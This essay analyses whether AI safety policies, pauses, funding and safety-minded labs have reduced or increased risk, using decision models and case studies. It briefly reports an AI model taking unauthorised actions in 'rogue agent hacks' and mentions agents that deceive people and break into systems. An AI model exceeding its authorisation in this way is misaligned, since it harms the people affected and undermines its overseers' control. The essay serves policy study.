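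The stronger case for backfire is that state bills provoked federal attempts to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

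These attempts came after SB 1047, which may have made the industry more determined, but they would very likely have happened without it. States had introduced hundreds of AI bills on subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and companies would have wanted one national standard anyway. The executive order's example is a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, which the state's governor signed before Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

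The campaign also didn't stop other states from following California. New York's legislature had already approved a similar measure, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and New York's governor signed a revised version that December. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Lima-Strong (2025) agreed in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* that it could serve as a template, unless Congress overrode it.

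Two years after the veto, politics had moved towards regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The same analysis found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests. The result counts against the idea that SB 1047 did lasting damage to the cause, but it doesn't show that the bill helped. Candidates campaigned on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, which would have been issues without SB 1047.

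The worry about pre-emption came up more directly in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have overridden some state laws, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

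In the formula above, a federal law like this could have a positive b because it would apply in every state. But it could also lower p₁ by stopping states from going further and by letting Congress feel it had dealt with the problem. This matters more if the stronger bill had a real chance of passing. If it didn't, Anthropic's version would displace only state laws, which would be a smaller loss.

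### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but no separate duties for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it quickly, it would have locked in the wrong standard for the systems that most worry safety researchers.

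Instead, negotiations lasted long enough for lawmakers to add rules on general-purpose models. Under the final text, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026.

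In November 2025, before that last date, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. Most of the duties would start by December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices by August 2028. The official reason was that the standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late. Companies had also asked for a delay, and European leaders had become more worried about falling behind the United States and China.

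The Act probably provoked some of this backlash, since without its duties there would have been no lobbying to postpone them. But much of the opposition came before lawmakers had agreed on the Act. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most capable models in late 2023.

A delay also isn't a backfire, because a duty that starts 16 months late still starts sooner than one that nobody enacts. The Act would have set regulation back only if Europe would otherwise have had better rules by then, either from the EU or from individual countries that the Act now prevents from making their own. That seems unlikely, because the countries with the most important AI companies were the ones asking for lighter rules.

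The delay also mostly affects rules on uses such as hiring, rather than rules on catastrophic risk. The Commission's proposal kept the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Those duties could still fail if regulators don't enforce them, but that problem is separate from the delay.

### Would a pause backfire?

Fear of backfire is strongest for proposals to pause the training of more capable models. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of an online debate in September 2023, Nora Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in at least three ways.

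Belrose's first objection is that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, and a pause would leave them with nothing stronger than GPT-4. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose models worth studying, and she thinks the theory they produced instead was of little use at best and that some of it misled people. This objection is weaker now, because researchers limited to today's models could study AI agents that deceive people, work together and break into other companies' systems.

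Her second reason is a hardware overhang. Most proposals would pause model training but not chip development, so companies could suddenly train much stronger models once the pause ended, leaving less time to notice and correct faults. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which means a 16-fold increase over ten years. At that rate, a six-month pause would add only about 15%, and a two-year pause about 74%. The overhang is therefore a much better argument against a long pause that ends abruptly than against a short one.

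Belrose's third reason is that a pause would push research underground or into countries with looser rules. The harm depends on how much work moves. If work elsewhere is three times as dangerous, total risk rises only when more than a third of the paused work moves. This calculation leaves out any extra investment by governments trying to get ahead, which she also expects.

A worldwide pause would avoid this last problem, but Belrose doubts that countries would agree to one, since AI promises such large economic and military advantages. She would oppose it even if they did, because she thinks the global authority needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

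David Manheim, who favours regulation, replied that treaties don't have to work perfectly to be useful. Arms control agreements have limited nuclear weapons, countries have largely stopped using the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and neither has led to a world government. His examples answer the point about tyranny better than the point about incentives, because no country expected to gain global dominance by producing ozone-depleting chemicals.

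Some supporters wanted a better-timed pause that would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last no longer than the leading country's advantage over its rivals. This would give alignment researchers stronger models to study and limit the overhang, but somebody would have to recognise the right moment. Matthew Barnett argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause might not stay short. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but governments have turned other moratoriums into lasting bans. Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good, and that campaigning for a pause without specifying its terms makes an indefinite one more likely.

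The dispute has since shifted from what an ideal pause would do to what kind of pause campaigners would get. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects a "second best" version in which the United States stops alone, without controls on chip exports or limits on what companies do with models internally. He thinks this would be worse than nothing. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that Leicht's scenario assumes an odd coincidence, in which campaigners have enough influence to make a pause popular but not enough to shape it. It also predicts that US security officials would oppose stopping alone, and that the president would either veto such a pause or negotiate an international one instead.

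Leicht answered that this coincidence isn't so odd, because a broad movement against AI, driven by concern about jobs and electricity prices, could easily adopt the demand for a pause and ignore the parts that are expensive and hard to negotiate. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres is some evidence against this, since it would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. But it is only a proposal, and Leicht is worried about which provisions would survive bargaining.

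Their disagreement depends on a few numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a good international pause by one percentage point and the chance of a bad national pause by four, and that the good pause would do five times as much good as the bad one would do harm. The campaign then does slightly more good than harm in expectation. If it raises the chance of the bad pause by six points instead, it backfires.

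Leicht prefers to start with transparency, then add outside audits, then narrow measures for whatever risks remain. His critic asks what happens if the audits find that a system is too dangerous to build. If no one has the power to act on that finding, the audit may only document the problem. That doesn't mean campaigners should demand a pause first, though, because the audit might persuade lawmakers to grant that power.

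### Who will use the power?

A cautious funder might support policies that only give a government more options, such as the authority to block a dangerous model. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that this isn't neutral either, because the funder doesn't know who will be in office when those options are used or what those officials will want.

An option can be worse than no option when somebody else decides how to use it. If you decided, you could always leave it alone, so having it would never be worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that officials never use a new power, a 22% chance that they use it well and do 10 units of good, and an 18% chance that they abuse it and do 10 units of harm. The power's expected value is +0.4 units. If the last two probabilities were swapped, it would be −0.4.

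Karnofsky thinks that most policies either centralise or decentralise power, and that their chance of doing harm therefore approaches 50%. But in the same interview he says he sees no way to reach a low level of risk from AI without government policy. The design of a law can also change the odds of harm. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, for instance, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates saw this requirement as a weakness, but it would also have made the power harder to abuse.

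Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described the conflict more fully in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. People worried about losing control of AI often prefer to have only a few developers, because a small number can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But if this works, a very small group ends up with an extremely powerful technology, and she thinks history gives little reason to expect that to go well. Strict rules can unintentionally have the same result if they are so demanding that no newcomer can compete.

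Wiblin, who also hosted this interview, pointed out that the right policy depends on how likely each disaster is, and that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a licensing law would cut that chance by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance of a small group seizing power, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who starts at 50% would call the law a clear success, because it removes five points of risk and adds one. Someone who starts at 0.1% would call it a clear backfire, because it removes a hundredth of a point and adds one. The break-even point is a 10% chance of losing control, so people should favour the law only if their estimate is higher than that.

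Toner doesn't think either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible is the answer. She prefers measures that help with one danger without making the other worse, such as more disclosure by companies, more technical expertise in government, and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. SB 53's reporting duties fit this approach, even if they are weak.

She is most sceptical of rules meant to prevent any spread of dangerous AI abilities. The first model with a given ability may be very expensive to build, but within a few years many groups can build one like it. Preventing that would require intrusive monitoring of who owns chips and how they use them, and she expects determined attackers to evade it. Such a rule could fail to stop the spread and still leave a government with dangerous surveillance powers.

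Toner would instead prepare society for a specific ability during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between the first warning of that ability and its wide availability. This partly escapes Collingridge's dilemma, because people know what they are preparing for and the technology hasn't yet spread. But she admits that the buffer may be too short, and that the idea deals with misuse by people, not misaligned AI. Wiblin added that some threats, particularly engineered pandemics, may be too hard to adapt to. If so, a government that relied on adaptation could realize too late that it needed to restrict the models.

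## Did founding safety-minded AI companies reduce risk?

A company founded to make AI safer can hire excellent researchers, build leading models and earn billions of dollars, yet leave everyone in more danger than if it had never been founded. Kulveit feared harm from competent teams that achieve what they planned, and the frontier AI companies are the clearest case for testing that fear. They plainly had an effect, so failure risk hardly applies, but people disagree about whether the effect was good.

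### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral thesis. He and Hassabis met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute organised. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI started the next year as a non-profit. Its founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, didn't want Google alone to control the most powerful AI. Open Philanthropy (2017) summarised OpenAI's mission, when announcing a grant to it, as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. Most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing AI research.

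Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks by 2016 and wondering whether to be in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risks depended heavily on the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, so a careful company could lower the total risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". This is the right test and a demanding one, because it counts the company's effect on its rivals as well as its own conduct.

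DeepMind's success helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and many of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Each founding also added a competitor, whatever it did for safety.

### The $30 million grant

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky joined the board, where he and one other member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

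Open Philanthropy wanted close ties with an industry group that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the field and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to qualify. It hoped to use these ties to improve conditions for safety research, make concern about AI more respectable and help shape policy once powerful AI looked close. The size of its grant to OpenAI reflected its hits-based approach to giving. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

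OpenAI did become that important, but Open Philanthropy did not discuss the chance that a stronger OpenAI would bring dangerous AI closer or intensify a race. It did discuss whether OpenAI had been right to favour distributing AI broadly. When deciding whether to renew the grant, it planned to ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force "and/or" whether the partnership was helping it become one, so OpenAI could have met the first condition even if the grant had changed nothing.

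Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties left fewer well-informed people who could assess the grant independently, though they don't show that it was a mistake.

Influence through the board also proved fragile. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Two years later its members, who by then included Helen Toner, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

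The money probably did little to speed OpenAI up, because the organisation had other large sources of funding. The funder's endorsement may have mattered more if it persuaded safety-minded people to work there. If the partnership led OpenAI to employ five extra safety researchers for three years, it added 15 researcher-years of safety work. The measure used for RLHF counts a speed-up as lost time for 300 safety researchers, so those 15 researcher-years would offset a speed-up of about 18 days. Even if ChatGPT sped AI up by 16 weeks, Habryka's highest estimate, the loss would outweigh the gain only if the grant was responsible for more than about a sixth of that speed-up.

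### What a careful company can do

In his 2025 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky described three ways of reducing risk that he thinks only a competitive frontier company can use. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt. It can make responsible behaviour an advantage in recruiting, which puts pressure on other companies to improve. And it can study its own powerful models and share evidence of their dangers.

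People in the field call the money, speed or usefulness lost to a safety measure the "safety tax". Karnofsky thinks a company that chooses its safety measures well can get a large benefit for a very small tax. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder for users to get around a model's safeguards.

Amodei says recruiting can spread good practice between companies. When candidates choose Anthropic because of something responsible it does, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in adopting the practice.

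The best-documented case of copying is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that these voluntary standards helped inform early AI laws. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, likewise describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's law and the EU AI Act.

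METR, which doesn't build frontier models, helped develop the idea and pitched it to companies, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. But some company had to adopt it first, and a policy from a university department would probably not have put the same pressure on OpenAI and Google.

Karnofsky also makes a claim about what would happen if careful people stayed away. He rejects the common picture of AI companies as trapped in a race that all of them would like to leave. In his view, too many don't believe in the danger or don't mind it. If Anthropic slowed down, they would welcome the news and find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he would expect only a slight slowdown, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to advance more slowly, but thinks such an exodus would do more harm than good.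 (He has a large financial interest in Anthropic's success, since he is now married to Daniela Amodei, its president.)

Events since then have made this picture less certain. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Employees don't set their companies' strategy, and welcoming a proposal doesn't commit a chief executive to anything. Still, if much of the industry would slow down provided others did, AI looks more like a coordination problem, which Karnofsky says it isn't, and an extra competitor does more harm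 than he allows.

### What it costs to lead

Amodei concedes part of the case against Anthropic when he writes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) describes the company's course as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. Amodei argues that refusing would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

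Karpf points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is now winning the race it warns about. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Investors have given Anthropic the money to continue. It raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the largest initial public offering ever.

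It is easy to exaggerate how much the industry's progress depends on Anthropic. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had vanished overnight, the frontier would therefore have fallen back by a few months at most. But rivals made some of their progress under pressure from Anthropic. They might have progressed more slowly without that pressure, or faster if they had employed Anthropic's researchers themselves.

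The race to the top can also make racing look responsible. Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Some of them might otherwise have worked on safety outside the industry, or refused to help build frontier models at all. A good reputation, even a deserved one, can therefore bring people into the race who would have stayed out.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, models how competition affects risk. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions p between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − p, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability p and causes a disaster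 with probability 1 − p.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose everybody takes precautions p and one team cuts its own by a tiny amount ε:

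- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth pe, the difference between its own success and a rival's, so the gain is εpe/μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at p = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is then

1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. A large μ means that skill matters much more than taking risks, so cutting corners gains a team little.

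Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker a team is, the more it gambles. In the other, everybody's capability is public. The leader then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close second place makes it careless. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
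|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge both make the race more dangerous here, but there are exceptions. If μ is 4, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two (4.0% risk against 4.7%), because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks with safety. Less hostility (e) lowers the risk in every case. For three teams with public capabilities and μ at 2, halving e lowers the risk from 53% to 32%.

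If researchers leave one of two leading companies to found a third, the risk in the right-hand column rises from 42% to 53%. Armstrong and colleagues instead recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their result about information also poses a problem for Karnofsky's argument, since a company that publishes what its models can do also shows rivals how they compare.

However, the model leaves out most of the arguments in Anthropic's favour. In the model, every team understands the danger equally well and would take full precautions if it had no rivals, but Karnofsky thinks many real companies would be careless even without rivals. The model's teams also can't copy each other's safety methods, and no government can regulate them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge some other simplifications, including that enmity is the same between every pair of teams and that nothing changes over time. The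 model also leaves out one of the main harms, because adding a team in the model doesn't make AI arrive any sooner.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests numbers for a race between companies that aren't equally careful. Suppose the risk of things going badly is 20% if Anthropic gets to powerful AI first and 40% if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its presence lowers the total risk from 40% to about 33%. But if competition from Anthropic makes its rivals more reckless, the benefit disappears once the risk from a rival getting there first reaches 50%.

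The commenter was explaining why Anthropic shouldn't stop alone in 2026. Founding it was a different decision, because the founders could have stayed at OpenAI. Suppose they had stayed and reduced OpenAI's risk to 30%, and that OpenAI and one other company were equally likely to be first. The risk without Anthropic would then have been 35%, and founding it would have backfired if its rivals' risk rose from 40% to 42.5% as a result. So someone can consistently think that Anthropic should never have been founded and that closing it now would be a mistake.

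### The end of the pause pledge

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its original Responsible Scaling Policy to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were racing ahead.

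Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic replaced the pledge with promises to publish a list of safety goals, grade itself on them, and report on the risks from its models every three to six months.

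If the founders had worked elsewhere, there would have been no pledge to withdraw. Withdrawing it makes the world worse than that alternative only if people had relied on the pledge, perhaps by joining the company or seeing less need for a law, or if rivals copy the withdrawal as they copied the policy. The episode is more useful for judging the next such company. A funder who backs one because its founders promise to stop when things get dangerous should expect competition to weaken that promise.

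Anthropic stopped some training later that year without a binding pledge. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic was the second of the leading companies to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI, which had delayed training following the Hugging Face break-in. The pause is therefore little evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, the company its founders left. Comparing the two companies also can't show what safety-minded founders contribute, because OpenAI had such founders too.

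### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, organised the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also object to its use of "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

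The organisers cite the dropped pause commitments. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Safety advocates had made the same charge about Anthropic's leaked draft law.

The coalition's breadth makes the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, but also harder to interpret. Stephen Casper and Nate Soares, who signed it, both worry that AI is advancing too fast. Guillaume Verdon also signed it, but he founded a movement to speed AI up, so he presumably doesn't consider acceleration Anthropic's main fault.

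The signatories agree about Anthropic's conduct, but whether the world would be safer without it is a separate question. They acknowledge that its rivals are racing too. A company can be far from safe and still be safer than the one that would have taken its place.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the shared worry as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a fair warning about the argument that better people should be in charge. Anyone who trusts themselves more than the current leader can make that argument, and it helped justify founding OpenAI and later Anthropic. Even if each group is right about its own good intentions, the race can still become more crowded.

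### Six weeks, or two to three days

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a language model. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. He added that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

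One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's announced delay was safety-washing, since the company had perhaps just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Neither had evidence about what Anthropic would otherwise have done, which is needed to tell whether the delay changed anything.

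Even a genuine delay may gain little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. For 300 safety researchers, two and a half days amount to about two researcher-years. This estimate excludes any benefit from a better-aligned model or better-protected weights, which were the delay's stated purpose.

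Amodei also promised, as an experiment, that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

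These are modest gains by the standards of people asking for a slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and probably an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new promise, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

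The estimate of 2 to 3 days weakens the case for Anthropic in one respect, because it implies that a leading company gains the world almost no time by delaying a training run for six weeks. Such a delay can matter only through how other companies and governments respond. But the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic's existence has made little difference to the pace of AI, because Lifland's group modelled a delay to one stage of training at a company that keeps doing research. Without Anthropic, its researchers would have spent five years elsewhere and its rivals would have had one fewer competitor.

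## How to estimate the chance of no effect and the chance of harm

Unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, a new project may have no effect at all. A potential funder has to estimate both the chance that it would have an effect and the chance that the effect would be good, and evidence about the first is of little use in estimating the second.

### Failure leaves a record

Failures are fairly easy to spot, so a funder can count them. A team misses its milestones, other researchers can't replicate its result, or two years pass and no developer has adopted its method. If companies took up three of the last 30 projects of a certain kind, a reasonable first guess at q, the chance that such a project matters, is 10%. The true rate is probably between 2% and 27%.

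The same record is much less informative about s, the chance that an effect is good, because only three of the projects had any effect. Even if all three clearly helped, s could plausibly be as low as 30%. If s is around 60%, a funder would need about 90 projects that had an effect to estimate it to within ten percentage points. With q at 10%, the funder would have to look back on about 900 projects, far more than they are likely to have seen of any one kind.

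Judging whether each effect was good also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Scared Straight, an American programme, took teenagers into prisons to frighten them away from crime. Randomised trials found that participants went on to commit more crimes than similar teenagers who hadn't taken part. Without that comparison group, evaluators would have seen that some participants offended and others didn't, and might have concluded that the programme worked for only some of them.

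Most AI safety projects can't have a comparison group, because there is only one AI industry. The next best evidence comes from asking other people what they had planned, as Hobbhahn and Chan did when they asked architecture researchers what had motivated their work. But people forget their abandoned plans, and someone who never started a project because the field looked crowded may not think of it as a plan. So it is best to collect this evidence early. Before making a grant, a funder can write down who else might do the work and when, then check two years later.

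### A procedure in five steps

Suppose a small group asks for money to write a standard for auditing frontier AI models. All the numbers below are invented.

1. Fix the baseline and the horizon. No other group has announced a standard, but a better-qualified one might start within two years. The funder chooses a horizon of five years, which is long enough for a standard to spread and short enough for someone to check the estimate. (If DiGiovanni is right, no such estimate can cover the very distant future.)
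2. Estimate q. The group has an 80% chance of finishing the standard. If it does, there is a 25% chance that a company or government adopts it, and then a 50% chance that this changes what the adopter does. Multiplying these gives 10%.
3. List the routes to harm, saying in each case who would do what differently. Companies that pass the audit might drop other precautions. The better-qualified group might also see that someone has taken on the job and never start, which could happen even if nobody uses the standard.
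4. Estimate s, the gain G and the harm H separately. It is easiest to give each possible result its own probability and size.
5. Find the value of s at which the decision flips, and see how far the estimate is from it.

| Result | Probability | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The standard changes behaviour for the better | 8% | +10 |
| The standard changes behaviour, but companies drop other precautions | 2% | −15 |
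| The standard changes nothing, but a better group never starts | 4.5% | −5 |
| No effect | 85.5% | 0 |

If we count only the cases where the standard changes behaviour, the project has an 80% chance of helping. Including the group that never starts raises q from 10% to 14.5% and lowers s to 55%. A project can therefore backfire even if it achieves none of its goals, and a funder who takes q to be the chance of success will miss those cases.

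The average harm is about 8.1, so the break-even value of s is 45%, and the project's expected value is about +0.28. But the funder could also spend the money on something else. If the best alternative would do c units of good, the project is the better choice only when

s > (H + c/q) / (G + H).

With c at 0.2, the break-even point rises to 52%, only three percentage points below the estimate. A higher failure risk also raises the break-even point, because a lower q makes c/q larger. For a given gain and harm, a long shot therefore needs better odds of doing good to be worth choosing over the alternative.

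The decision now depends heavily on the guess that a standard which changes nothing still has a 5% chance of keeping the better group away. If that chance is above about 7%, the alternative is a better use of the money, and above about 11%, the project does harm on average. But the funder would make the same decision whether the group's chance of finishing was 70% or 90%. An applicant's track record mostly helps estimate the chance of finishing, while a few phone calls to people who might write a rival standard would help estimate the chance of keeping the better group away, which matters more.

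### How Rethink Priorities simulates harm

Rethink Priorities released a procedure close to this one in 2023 as part of its cross-cause model, which by default gives a large AI safety project a 97.3% chance of having no effect. The model runs 150,000 simulations by default, and in each one the project randomly succeeds, does nothing or backfires. A simpler calculation might account for a 30% chance of failure by reducing the project's value by 30%. The average should be the same, but the simulations also show users how often the project achieves nothing.

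One user who ran the default AI project found no effect in more than 99.6% of simulations. This is higher than 97.3% because lowering a risk usually doesn't change what happens. If a project reduces the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, only one simulation in 1,000 turns out differently.

One commenter pointed out that the defaults made the large AI project more likely than the small one to have no effect, even though extra money should make both success and backfire more likely. One member of the team agreed. Another defended the low chance of an effect by saying that alignment may be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough that the money isn't needed. But he thought it plausible that the model should have a higher chance of an effect and a lower chance of a good one, since a few billion dollars would probably change something, for better or worse.

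Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested how much these inputs matter by modelling 12 hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk, each costing $100 million. The three projects below have the same range of possible gains. In the last column, bad results count slightly more than good ones, in proportion to how bad they are.

| Project | q | s | Harm as a share of the gain | Average healthy years of life gained per $1,000 | Score with extra weight on bad results |
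|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 20% | 55% | 10–100% | 13 | About −8 |
| Scenario 3 | 90% | 55% | 10–60% | 88 | About −6 |
| Scenario 4 | 90% | 90% | 10–60% | 188 | About +32 |

Scenario 3 is nearly seven times as good as Scenario 1 on average, mostly because it is much more likely to have an effect. Yet a funder who is slightly more worried about bad results would rather do nothing than fund either. Raising s from 55% to 90% only doubles the average, but it makes the project worth funding on both measures. In *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, Duffy (2023) found an even larger reversal for a risky project with very long-term benefits. The project had the highest expected value of the options she compared, but was far worse than doing nothing under moderate aversion to failure and harm.

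These results can't show whether real projects do good on average, because Duffy assumed that they do. She also assumed that the harm from a backfire is only a fraction of the gain from a success. With s at 55%, the average becomes negative only if the harm is more than about 1.2 times the gain, which her ranges exclude. She lists both assumptions among those that favour existential risk work.

When Rethink Priorities' 2023 model allowed for a long future, the expected value of reducing existential risk switched between positive and negative from one run of 150,000 simulations to the next. The sign became stable only after billions of simulations, because rare results have enormous values. If one simulation in a million accounts for most of the value, a run of 150,000 has only about a 14% chance of including one. This is a limitation of the calculation that more computing power fixes, rather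 than evidence of deep uncertainty about the project.

Assuming that the inputs are independent can produce errors that more computing power wouldn't fix. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, their expected value could be "massively negative". Suppose a project has a 60% chance of helping in 99% of possible futures, but only a 45% chance in the remaining 1%, where the stakes are 1,000 times as high. If it otherwise does as much harm as it would have done good, its expected value is negative, even though it has almost a 60% chance of helping overall. Multiplying the average s by the average G would wrongly give a positive value.

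In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations between causes. The model scores each recipient under eight attitudes to risk, some of which give much more weight to avoiding harm. It also lowers the value of each extra dollar as a recipient gets more money. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that this adjustment doesn't distinguish between a falling chance of success and a rising chance of backfire.

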